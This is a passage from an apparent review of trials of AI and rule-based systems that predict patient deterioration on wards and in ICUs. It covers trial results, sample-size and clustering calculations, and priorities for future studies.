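Yin and colleagues pooled trials of technologies that watch for deterioration outside ICUs. For prediction models, the odds ratio for death compared with usual care was 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, so the data fit either a large benefit or a large harm. This estimate left out CONCERN, whose result was on a different scale. For rule-based alerts, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an even wider interval.

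Accurate alerts can fail to improve outcomes. In a trial published in 2013, which *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises, researchers followed 19,116 patients on the medical wards of one US hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and ICU transfer, but sending them to the nurse manager did not change the rate of either.

An alert based on the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, has had better results. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, of an alert that warned physicians about patients at high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome. The warnings went directly to physicians, while the 2013 alerts went to a manager, but the two trials differed in too many ways to show that this explains the better result.

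*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a stepped-wedge trial of a cardiac arrest model in several South Korean hospitals. Some members of the team work for VUNO, a medical AI company.

### Randomised trials inside intensive care

Munoz and colleagues found ten randomised trials in adult ICUs, which together had enrolled about 100,000 patients by November 2025, but half of the trials tested decision support that did not use AI. In eight trials, at least one measure of care improved, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. Only two reported fewer deaths, one with a sepsis prediction model and the other with a machine learning early-warning system. Most of the rest found no consistent effect on patients.

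The sepsis trial is probably the small one that Boussina and colleagues describe. It included 142 patients in intensive care or on wards, and those whose care used a prediction model had fewer deaths and shorter stays. Trials this small tend to exaggerate benefits. With 71 patients in each group and a death rate of 20%, about 14 control patients would die, and the difference would be statistically significant only if about five or fewer died in the other group. A moderate real benefit would therefore reach significance only if chance made it look larger.

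The other trials may have found no effect on patients because ICU staff already see most deterioration coming, because the trials were too small, or because staff didn't act on the models' output. Munoz and colleagues found that reports often left out the version of the algorithm and how staff used it, so readers can't tell which explanation applies.

Some newer ICU trials measure only accuracy. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* reports a confirmatory trial of DeepiCARS, an approved device. The device was at least as sensitive as a standard score based on vital signs and produced about 17 times fewer alarms. That would spare nurses much work, but the researchers say that only further studies can show whether patients do better. The randomised NAVOY Sepsis trial in Malmö also measured accuracy. The BEACON trial in Bern measures outcomes and runs into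 2027.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 20% of ICU patients die and researchers want to detect a fall to 18%. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of patients in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen error rates. Here that is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,000.

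| Death rate falls from 20% to | Patients per arm | Patients in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 16% | 1,400 | 2,900 |
| 15% | 900 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 200 | 400 |

A unit with 1,000 admissions a year would need 12 years to enrol 12,000 patients. The 1,962 patients planned for BEACON would be enough to detect a fall to 15%, before allowing for clustering.

Clustering increases the required sample size further. Patients in the same unit share staff and routines, so each extra patient from a unit adds less information than a patient from a new one. Researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ measures how alike patients in the same unit are. With 500 patients per unit and an assumed, modest ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is about 6.

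In a crossover trial, researchers compare each unit with itself, which removes most of the differences between units. The multiplier falls by m × η, where η measures how alike a unit's patients are across the two periods. The table uses an assumed η of 0.008.

| Design, for a fall from 20% to 18% | Units | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation, no contamination | Any number | 12,000 |
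| Cluster randomisation, 500 patients per unit | 145 | 72,000 |
| Crossover, 500 patients per unit in each period | 24 | 24,000 |

Twenty-four ICUs, a realistic number for a national network, could run that crossover in a year if each had 1,000 admissions. The saving depends on units staying stable between periods, and a surge halfway through could eliminate it.

Even these figures are based on a generous effect. If the 24-bed unit in the earlier example admits 1,000 patients a year, a two-point fall in mortality means 20 fewer deaths. The model flags 48 of the unit's 80 events a year, so the alerts would have to save 20 of those 48 patients. If they saved one in 20, mortality would fall only from 20% to 19.76%, and detecting that would take about 430,000 patients per arm.

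Most patients in such a trial never have an alert, so their outcomes only add noise. Researchers could instead run the model silently for everyone and randomise each patient at their first alert. If 250 of the unit's 1,000 patients had an alert and 35% of them died, the same number of lives saved would lower their death rate by about one percentage point. Each arm would then need about 35,000 patients with alerts, drawn from about 140,000 admissions. That is a third as many admissions, but still far too many for one hospital. The same staff would also treat both groups.

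One hospital can't show that a prediction model saves lives unless the effect is very large. It can measure outcomes that the alert affects more directly, such as time to antibiotics, hours on a ventilator or staff time, and join other hospitals in a study to measure mortality.

### What future studies should measure first

Berkhout and colleagues found almost no ICU models in clinical use. They want researchers to move from testing models on old records to testing whole systems in practice. The list below starts with the priorities that have the strongest evidence.

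1. **Supply the data automatically.** The case rests on typing times measured in ICUs, which make hourly manual entry for a whole unit impractical. A trial that relies on research staff to type in data tests a service that no unit could keep running, so a trial of an hourly model should not begin until the feed works.

2. **Compare each prediction with when clinicians already knew.** At Michigan, the original Epic sepsis model ranked patients no better than chance before the first sepsis order. Those were patients from the whole hospital, and ICUs need the same test. Burger and colleagues have begun to compare ICU clinicians' own predictions with a model's. A unit can do this cheaply in a silent run by asking the nurse and doctor each shift which patients they expect to deteriorate, and it may find that a trial would be pointless.

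3. **Report the share of predictions that arrived on time with complete inputs.** In Bern, old laboratory results made patients who were about to deteriorate look safe. If a trial finds no benefit and does not report this share, nobody can tell whether the model failed or never received its data. Software can log it at almost no cost.

4. **Use several sites.** COMPOSER's benefit at one of two emergency departments is direct evidence that a result may not carry over even within one health system. The sample sizes point the same way. This ranks below the first three because adding hospitals to a trial of a model with a broken feed would waste more people's time.

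5. **Measure staff minutes as an outcome.** At 32 alerts a day and three minutes each, the 24-bed unit would spend about 580 hours a year on alerts, or 12 hours for each event that the model flags. Those minutes are assumed, because hardly anyone has measured them. Yin and colleagues also want trials to report workload, alert burden and the time until someone assesses the patient. Observers should time staff in both groups, since a good model might save work elsewhere.

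6. **Publish failures.** Yin and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out publication bias in their pooled trials. The registry lists the study of NAVOY's automatic data feed as completed but gives no results. This is weaker evidence, since there is no way to count what nobody reports, but publishing is cheap. Better reporting would help too: among the studies that Berkhout and colleagues assessed, 25% of those citing a reporting standard had an unclear risk of bias, compared with 43% of the others.

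7. **Measure performance in a surge.** The study of 24 US hospitals in the first COVID-19 wave counted alerts but not how many were correct. Surges matter, but researchers can't schedule one. Trials should say in advance how they will analyse surge months, and keep the model's log running when staff switch off the alerts.

A hospital with little money could do the second and third within its silent run, before it needs a trial at all.

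### Slow studies and fast-changing models

A trial can take years, and the model may have changed by the time the results arrive. SCREEN's last follow-up was in October 2021, and JAMA published the results in March 2025. Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022, and the first large multicentre test appeared in 2026. A supplier could reasonably object that hospitals can learn nothing about version 3 from a trial of version 1.

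The objection is stronger for studies of accuracy than for studies of outcomes. A new version of the model can change its accuracy overnight, but whether patients benefit also depends heavily on things outside the model. The 2013 ward alerts, for example, were accurate but did not improve outcomes. Who receives the alerts, how many arrive and what staff do next can all stay the same through several updates, so a trial of that routine stays useful for longer than a trial of the algorithm.

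Trials can also be quicker. Most of SCREEN's delay came after the last patient had left the trial. Software that enrols patients and collects outcomes through the EHR, as in the PRECISE sepsis trial, removes much of the work of running a trial. Hospitals that introduce a model ward by ward could randomise the order, which takes little extra effort and turns the rollout into a stepped-wedge trial.

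Researchers can also plan for updates by writing a protocol that allows recalibration and repairs to the feed, and by logging which version produced each score. For a larger change, the hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one and compare which patients each would flag, and when. If the results are nearly the same, the earlier study result probably still applies. If the new version flags a very different set of patients, or twice as many, the hospital should randomise some units to the new version and keep the rest on the old one.
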